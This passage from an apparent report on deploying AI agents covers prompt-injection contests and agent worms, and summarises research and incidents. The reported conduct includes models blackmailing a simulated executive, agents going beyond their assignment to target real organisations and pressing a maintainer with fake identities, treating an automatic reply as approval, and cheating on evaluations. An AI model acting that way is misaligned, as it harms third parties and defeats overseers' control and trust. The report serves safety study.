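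The contest has since become a regular event. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week round in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, like the shop's, were more vulnerable on average than agents that write code or operate a computer screen. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

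Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the late-2025 round, so they had apparently not run out of ideas when it closed. Skill was very unevenly distributed. Dziemian and colleagues sorted near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios into five groups. The attacks in the largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five groups. If the shop had four customers this skilled, a randomly chosen 1% canary would include at least one of them only about 4% of the time.

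Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop has a second model check refunds, as planned, many of the attacks that fool the agent would probably also fool a less robust checker, while a more robust checker could stop most of the attacks that fool a weak agent.

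The contest rates don't apply directly to the shop. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that must work in a single turn. But a real attacker can come back the next day with a follow-up message, which the contest did not allow.

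### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A customer whose request fails usually complains or gives up, but an attacker rewords it. If each attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, but published figures make it possible to check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes results for two later models on a Gray Swan benchmark in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts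 were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Only two of the four models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, took the same test, so the table doesn't show a trend across all four. In every row, though, repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks were impossible in half the scenarios and succeeded 2% of the time in the other half, the average success rate would still be 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts would produce at least one success in only 43% of scenarios.

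Repeated attempts still greatly increase the risk of a successful attack. For Opus 4.5, the risk rose thirteenfold between the first attempt and the hundredth. The safeguards Anthropic added to Opus 4.6 lowered its risk after 200 attempts only to 57.1%, though the same model resisted all 200 in a restricted coding environment. Opus 5 is far better, with a 2.0% risk within 15 attempts, but an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 50 similar targets would expect to get into one.

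Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, 94.3% of the time. The shop's choice of model could therefore change this risk by a factor of about 40, but developers often don't publish the figures needed to compare models. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic broke its results down by number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

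### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic released a Chrome browser agent in stages while running adversarial tests alongside it. The agent lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the customer's existing logins. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first stage, which was limited to 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic asked for people it could trust whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It also blocked the agent from financial sites and some other risky categories.

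| Date | Who could use the extension | Attack success in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 23.6% before new mitigations, 11.2% after |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | 3.8% for Opus 5 before safeguards and none with them, on a harder test |

The August 2025 tests consisted of 123 cases built from 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email posing as a request from the user's employer told Claude to delete messages, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic ran all the tests in an experimental mode in which Claude acts without most confirmations. By default, Claude asked users before high-risk actions such as purchases. The programmer Simon Willison called the 11.2% result "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without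 complete protection. That criticism seems right for the mode Anthropic tested, but the default settings and the small cohort reduced the danger, and Anthropic did not recommend the experimental mode.

All the percentages in the table came from tests. What Anthropic learned from users is much less clear. It wanted the pilot to reveal unsafe behavior and new attacks that its own tests did not cover. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that monitoring of real use now contributes to the company's library of attacks, along with automated attackers and outside testers. But none of Anthropic's three announcements gives the number of users who encountered an attack or the number of attacks that worked.

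A cohort of 1,000 users might easily have had no successful attacks. Suppose each user gave the agent ten tasks a day for a month, and one task in 100,000 ran into planted instructions. The cohort would encounter three attacks. If each had an 11.2% chance of working, all three would fail about 70% of the time. Choosing users without sensitive work was sensible, but it left attackers with less to steal, which makes a pilot without successful attacks even weaker evidence of safety.

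The extension has since grown to 3 million users, according to the Chrome Web Store listing cited in VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. At the same rates, that many users would face 9,000 attacks a month, about 1,000 of which would succeed, even if the larger user base didn't attract more attacks per user. The article also describes a flaw, found by outside researchers at Koi, that could have let an attacker send the agent instructions without the user clicking anything. Anthropic fixed it by tightening the extension's check on where instructions came from. Because the flaw was in the software around the model, testing Claude on malicious web pages probably wouldn't have revealed it.

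Attackers also made the tests obsolete. By August 2026 no attack in Anthropic's original evaluation succeeded against its newest models, so the company replaced it with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. On the harder test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on the test Anthropic had used that November. Anthropic had also changed the grading, the model's settings and the surrounding software, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 1.4% was the failure rate against attacks Anthropic already knew about, so a customer would have been wrong to read it as the chance that a determined attacker would get in.

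The same caution applies to the newest results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a fair sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable, and the result doesn't bound the risk from attack techniques that weren't tested.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

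An injected agent can pass the attacker's text to other agents. Two early experiments demonstrated this kind of spread: Morris II created prompts that copy themselves through applications built on language models, and Prompt Infection spread malicious instructions through messages between models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extended this to several agent products in real use, without human action. The instructions survived in files that the agents saved and later reread. *AgentWorm* (2026) studied a similar attack, in which an infected agent treats the planted text as part of its own configuration and passes it on during ordinary work. These experiments show that such spread is possible, but not how often it would happen among customers' agents, and no contest has measured it on the scale of the single-agent attacks.

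Spread of this kind can die out in a canary and take off in a full release. Suppose each infected conversation leaves the attacker's text on records that *m* later conversations will read, and the new version follows it with probability *q*. If the old version ignores the text, one infected conversation leads on average to

$$R = s \times m \times q$$

more. With *m* = 20 and *q* = 10%, *R* is 0.1 when the new version has 5% of traffic. An attack then reaches about 1.1 conversations in total, counting the first. At full release *R* is 2, so the number of newly infected conversations doubles at every step and passes 1,000 at the tenth. The threshold is 50% of traffic, well beyond the 10% stage.

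If the old version also follows the text, the infection spreads through the control group and spoils the comparison. Either way, the planted text stays in the shop's records after a rollback, as a faulty version's own notes would. Agents can also spread bad ideas without an attacker, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face intrusion, but an attacker can write text designed to spread.

### Whether paid attackers can stand in for real ones

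The shop can pay people to attack the agent while the canary is still small. At 1% of traffic, the lamp review would earn a criminal $80, which doesn't meet the incentive condition because the attack takes $2,000 of effort, but a $3,000 bounty would meet it. The contests suggest that attacks can be cheap to buy. The late-2025 round paid under $5 in prizes per successful attack, although many of those attacks were variations on one another. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI center helped with the research on that round, considers such contests a unique way to assess how systems hold up under pressure.

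Bounties can also test the whole product. The Beam report describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty, sponsored by several developers, that tested agents in the software customers use. Such a bounty would suit the shop better than a score for the model alone, since the flaw in Anthropic's extension was outside the model.

Paid attackers pursue the goal a contest sets, while criminals look for whatever the shop failed to protect. A bounty that was generous during the canary may also be too small at full release, when the lamp review is worth $8,000 to someone willing to break the law. Many people would still take $3,000 legally over a larger sum with a risk of prison, but the shop should raise the bounty as exposure grows. Gray Swan paid prizes to only 161 of the participants in its spring 2025 contest, so the shop may learn very little if its bounty doesn't attract the best few attackers.

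Automated attackers are cheaper and can run before every release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one the company built to find weaknesses before wider deployment, because human testing couldn't keep up and its latest models had saturated the common tests. But an automated attacker may keep finding the same attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained one small model separately on the attacks found by each of two tools. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set was easier to hijack afterward, failing on 19 of 40 hard tasks at worst, compared with 11 for the other. The pattern held in three of the four setups they tried. The test is small, but it is a good reason to count distinct techniques instead of successful attacks, since repeats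 of one technique add little information. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

Paid attackers are therefore a good substitute for real ones in finding holes, and the shop should hire them before each increase in traffic and each new permission. Their attacks can't show how often real attackers will cause failures, because that depends on how many come and what they want. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers also need defenses outside the model that limit what an agent can do with untrusted text. The shop could, for example, use a payment system that lets the agent credit only the customer it is talking to. The writer of the lamp review would then gain nothing from it, whatever share of traffic the agent handled. He could still try to talk the agent into crediting his own account, but only in one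 conversation at a time, and a monthly limit on credit per account would cap what he could take.

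## Experiments with broader permissions and longer tasks

An agent can do damage without an attacker, because a new permission may give it a better-scoring way to do its ordinary job.

### How a new permission adds plans

Suppose the shop scores its agent on closed tickets and tells it to close as many as it can. A customer asks about a parcel that neither the carrier nor the warehouse can trace. The agent can read orders, send email and issue refunds, and its best plan is to refund the customer and apologize. That closes 90% of such tickets for good, and the rest reopen because the customer wanted the parcel. The shop then lets the agent delete records to handle requests to close accounts. Its ticketing software happens to close any ticket whose order no longer exists, so the agent can now close tickets by deleting orders.

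| Plan | Tickets that stay closed | Possible before the change? | Possible after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the carrier again | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Refund and apologize | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the order | 100% | No | Yes |

An agent that picks the best-scoring plan switches from refunds to deletions on the day it gets the permission, although its model and instructions are the same as before. If *A* is the set of plans its permissions allow and *S* is the score, it chooses

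$$a^*(A) = \arg\max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

A new permission enlarges *A*, the set of actions available to the agent. The agent's best plan may then change to one that uses the new permission, and if it does, the shop's evidence is about a plan the agent no longer follows. After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. But an agent that would misuse a delete tool would have the same record if it had not yet been given one. The canary with the new permission may even look better than the control because it closes more tickets.

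Each added permission also multiplies the possible sequences of tool calls. With three tools and five steps there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences. Adding a deletion tool raises that to 1,024, of which 781 include at least one deletion. Most of these sequences are pointless, but in a few the calls may be harmful only in combination, such as refunding the wrong person and then deleting the order that would have revealed the mistake. Longer tasks have the same effect even if the permissions stay fixed. With four tools and ten steps there are about a million sequences.

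The formula is a simplification, because a language model doesn't list every plan and compare scores. The argument only requires that the agent be more likely to use plans that serve the goal better. Training encourages this by rewarding whatever scored well, and an agent that keeps trying approaches until one works is also doing a rough search. Instructions and safety training work against it, and a well-trained model may never consider deleting an order to close a ticket. The argument shows that the shop has no direct evidence about deletion, but it can't be used to predict how often the agent would delete orders.

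Early experiments showed that agents' behavior can change abruptly as they become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four environments where the reward didn't quite match what the designers wanted. They varied model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse on the real goal. In some cases, behavior changed qualitatively once capability crossed a threshold, and performance on the real goal fell sharply. A team raising capability in small steps would have seen reassuring results up to that point. These agents weren't language models, so the thresholds don't carry over to current systems.

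### Pressure without a change in access

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, where they could read and send email without approval. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In another, it could leak confidential documents to a competitor. In an extreme scenario, it could cause an executive's death by canceling an emergency alert. Models from every developer sometimes chose harm, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs of one version of the first scenario.

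Anthropic varied whether the company's aims conflicted with the goal it had given the model and whether the model faced replacement. Either the conflict or the threat of replacement could be enough to produce harmful behavior, which almost disappeared when the researchers removed both. Every model had the same access throughout, so the study can't show what happens when a company first gives an agent email. It does illustrate the argument about plans, because Anthropic had deliberately closed off harmless ways for the model to reach its goal. Removing good plans can make a bad one the best remaining, just as adding a bad one can.

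When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it thought the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model had written instead of running a controlled comparison, so whatever made the model suspicious in some runs could also have made it less likely to blackmail. The large gap still suggests that tests could understate the danger.

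In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments. The scenarios also came from a search for bad behavior. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propensity Inference* how this can mislead. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario in which the model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. They can't conclude from this that the threat caused the misbehavior, because they selected a scenario that happened to produce it with the threat in place, and almost any change would probably reduce it.

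Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also had to make such adjustments, because their first scenarios typically produced no misbehavior. They reduced the bias by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen models and conditions. They then independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. The misbehavior they measured was relatively mild, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

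AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the model a goal of its own multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5, as did giving it a conflict with its operators. At that ratio, a 1% rate becomes about 1.5% and a 40% rate becomes 50%. Instructions also had large effects, including whether the prompt encouraged the model to act independently or to consult people when unsure. The shop could therefore raise the rate of misbehavior without granting any new permission, by telling its agent to stop bothering the clerks. The study's 12 features did not include access to tools.

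### The UK institute's runs with live internet access

In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at simulated hacking exercises with seven models. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organizations.

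| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the incidents, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

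AISI set out to compare models and two versions of the exercise. It didn't run the same exercise without internet access, so its results don't isolate the effect of that access. The runs also differed by accident, because a faulty prompt in a number of them led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions, though. The nine Mythos 5 runs aren't nine independent observations, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

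According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI concedes that its setup partly enabled the behavior, but it had not expected anything this severe.

AISI had judged live internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment soon enough. The permission was the same, but newer models could do more with it. A plan that requires persuading a stranger to approve code isn't really available to a model that can't write persuasively or keep up a false identity. Switching to a stronger model can therefore make as many new plans possible as adding a tool, and the shop shouldn't assume that a permission is safe for the new model because it was safe for the old one.

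### The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again without the cyber filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the assignment in every case.

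Only the model changed between these three figures, but a new model differs from the old one in both skill and training. The figures count only completed attacks, so a model that tried and failed would score the same as one that never tried. Part of Astra's higher rate may therefore be greater competence. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made an unusual approach more attractive.

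AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At the shop, an agent that asks before deleting could likewise treat a clerk's automatic "out of office" message as approval.

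In December AISI reported on a different simulation that accidentally came close to testing the effect of access. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes a company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra got through it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. There were no runs with the intended access to compare, so nobody knows how much the extra access helped. AISI plans to test two starting positions next time, one inside the network and one outside. If it keeps the model and task the same, the comparison would isolate the effect of access on what an agent can do, but not on whether it stays within its assignment.

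### Cheating on long tasks

METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

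METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Task length completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. This suggests that cheating may be more common on longer tasks, but METR didn't publish a cheating rate by task length, and its longer tasks also differ from the short ones in difficulty and in the shortcuts they contain. METR believes the wording of the prompts can affect the rate too. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have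 to give a model the same problem with different time limits. AISI has done something similar for capability and reports that raising the limit on computing changes which tasks agents can solve. A longer run can make new plans feasible, but this result doesn't show how many of those plans are forbidden.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. It says it changed no conclusions as a result.

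AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in cyber tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some attempts. In one exercise that a setup error had made impossible, a model used an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterward, they called it wrong less than half the time, so the shop can't find bad deletions by asking its agent whether it made any.

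Impossible tasks recur in these experiments, as they did among the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A short task usually ends before the agent runs out of permitted ideas, whereas a long one gives it time to try others. Suppose a stuck agent has a 2% chance per hour of trying something forbidden. The chance that it does so at least once within *t* hours is

$$1 - 0.98^{t}$$

which is 2% for a one-hour task, 18% for ten hours and about 50% for 34 hours. The hourly risk probably isn't constant, since an agent is likely to try the obvious permitted ideas first. If so, a canary made up of one-hour tasks would be even less informative about a 34-hour one.

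### Changing one thing in a recorded run

Anthropic reports that runs lasted 10 to 34 hours in the cybersecurity tests in which its models reached real organizations through a connection left open by mistake. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth such incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Using the records of the three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in a run, edited the evidence the model saw and checked whether it acted differently. Since the model, its access and the earlier steps stayed the same, these reruns isolate causes better than the comparisons between models.

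The three models responded differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.
- **Claude Mythos 5** kept taking harmful actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, although it acknowledged more often that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **The internal research model** had stopped in the original run once it recognized a real target. In most reruns it continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.

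Anthropic has revised its first account of these incidents as a result. In July it attributed them mainly to a faulty test setup and to models that believed they were in a simulation. It now concludes that the models read the evidence with a bias toward continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

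The shop could copy this method without waiting for a disaster. It could restart the agent partway through a long conversation about an untraceable parcel, at the point where the agent runs out of ordinary options, and give it the delete tool. If the agent never tries to use the tool in 50 such restarts, that is direct evidence about the new plan, though only in those situations.

### Whether behavior at low permission predicts behavior at high permission

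A team could argue that an agent's behavior with limited permissions predicts its behavior with broader ones. For example, an agent that respects limits on refunds may also respect limits on deletion. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models and had described them in system cards. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had used low-level access to search for users' credentials. The shop can look for small versions of the same fault. If its agent marks tickets as solved when customers haven't replied, it will probably be inclined to misuse deletion too.

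However, small versions didn't reveal how bad the large ones would be. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Model rankings can also reverse when the situation changes. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares OpenAI's announcement with the outside findings on Astra. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A team that chose Astra because of OpenAI's test would have chosen the model that did worse in AISI's simulation. Both results can be correct because the tests offered the models different forbidden plans.

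A very clean record is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was overt and that OpenAI had caught it. If later models showed far less misbehavior, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Rehearsing wider access in a simulation

Simulation answers part of the original argument because it can make the new plan available to an agent without the real consequences. AISI's agents misbehaved on the live internet in July, and by the end of September the institute had run a simulated version on a model that wasn't yet public. In Anthropic's similar reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These simulations are probably the best evidence a developer can get before it widens access.

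These experiments are less useful for finding failures that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic had no exercise that combined mixed signs of being real with no permitted solution until after the incidents, when it added one. AISI likewise says that finding kinds of failure that haven't occurred in earlier models remains an open problem. The results are also harder to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave better on real systems, or their reasoning might be the same kind of excuse that Mythos 5 had made on the real internet.

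Testing time is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before giving staff broad use of the model as an agent. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use, partly because long runs on connected systems are hard to test quickly. More machines let a team run more simulations at once, but they can't fit a 34-hour run into a 24-hour review.

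### Whether contrived scenarios overstate the danger

These experiments almost certainly overstate how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI and Anthropic chose difficult tasks, told the models to hack and removed safeguards that customers' agents have. Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost none until they adjusted their scenarios. The 29.2% rate is therefore not a realistic estimate of how often the shop's agent would do something outrageous in a conversation.

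But even a greatly overstated rate can matter when a single event does serious damage. Suppose the shop's agent is 10,000 times less likely to make a ruinous deletion in a conversation than Astra was to complete an attack in AISI's simulation. It would still make one in about every 34,000 conversations, or one every three or four days at the shop's full traffic. The factor of 10,000 is invented, and the experiments give no way to estimate the real one. They do show which conditions the shop should worry about, namely a task with no permitted solution, plenty of time and a tool that would make the problem go away.

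### A test of permissions alone

None of the experiments described here changes only an agent's permissions. The shop could run one that does on a copy of its database, giving two groups of agents the same model, instructions and tickets, but only one group the delete tool. Clerks who don't know which group handled a ticket could then judge how many customers ended up worse off. Counting deletions wouldn't be a fair comparison, because only one group can make them. Many of the tickets should have no good solution, since easy ones would rarely lead either group to do harm.

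With 1,000 tickets in each group, a rise in the share of customers harmed from 1% to 3% would be easy to detect. But if the delete tool caused a disaster in one ticket in 1,000, the shop would have a 37% chance of seeing no disasters during the test. To separate the effect of longer time limits from that of the tool, the shop would need to repeat the test with longer limits, which would bring the number of groups from two to four.

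## What usage data show about how agents are trusted and supervised

The companies that run agents can count how many actions the agents take in ordinary use and how many of those actions a person checks. Incident reports and experiments don't provide these counts, but Anthropic has published such counts since February 2026.

### A sample of a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of one tool, from agents that other companies have built on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions. The second is sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow these from start to finish, but nearly all of them involve programming.

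Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify each call from its context. Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It judged that 73% had some human involvement and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. This irreversible category is broader than the irrevocable actions described earlier, because a second email can often correct the first.

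Irreversible actions are a small share of agent calls, but they add up at high volume. The sample contains about 8,000 of them. At the same rate, a service whose agents made 10 million calls a day would take 80,000 irreversible actions daily. If one in 1,000 of those were a mistake, the service would make 80 irreversible mistakes a day, and a canary with 5% of the traffic would make four. The volume and error rate are hypothetical, and a team can substitute its own.

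The 0.8% is also an average over different kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Customer service made up a few percent at most. If the shop's agent makes five calls per conversation and one of them is an email to the customer, 20% of its calls are irreversible by Anthropic's definition, or 10,000 a day at full release. The shop should therefore count its own agent's actions rather than rely on the average.

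Small classification errors could greatly change a share this low. If Claude mislabeled only 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it identified no person involved, but sometimes identified one where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible to Anthropic, although some customers may review their agents' work afterward, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also couldn't separate real actions from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security evaluations.

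### How long agents run and how often people step in

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause and that experienced users were probably also trusting the agent with more. Exposure can therefore grow between releases, when no canary is running.

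People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and some of the extra trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

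But interruptions are weak evidence that people are catching damage. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People also seem to supervise difficult work less. In the API sample, Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having a person involved, compared with 67% on the most complex.

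An outside data set, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), allows a partial check. It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The comparison below uses only the Claude Code sessions.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
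| Turns the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent writes |
| Claude stopping to ask a question | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt |

The Anthropic and Stanford data both show that most turns are short and a few are very long. They differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often, which matters because Anthropic presents Claude's questions as a form of oversight. The difference may arise because the Stanford data run later into 2026, because they come from early adopters, or because the two teams counted questions differently. A team that relies on its agent to ask when unsure should measure how often the agent does so.

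Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. So these users were paying attention, but they objected after the turn had ended. Objecting at that point works well for code the user hasn't yet adopted, but badly for a payment.

Teams that build agents for their own companies seem to be more cautious. *How are AI agents used?*, by Stein (2026), cites a survey of practitioners, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In Claude Code, each prompt sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions. A typical session has about four turns,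 or 40 actions. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, the chance of at least one in a session would be

$$1 - 0.992^{40} \approx 27\%$$

This is only an illustration, because the 0.8% comes from other companies' agents, and irreversible actions probably cluster in certain sessions.

### What an approval prompt catches

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews these requests in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97%.

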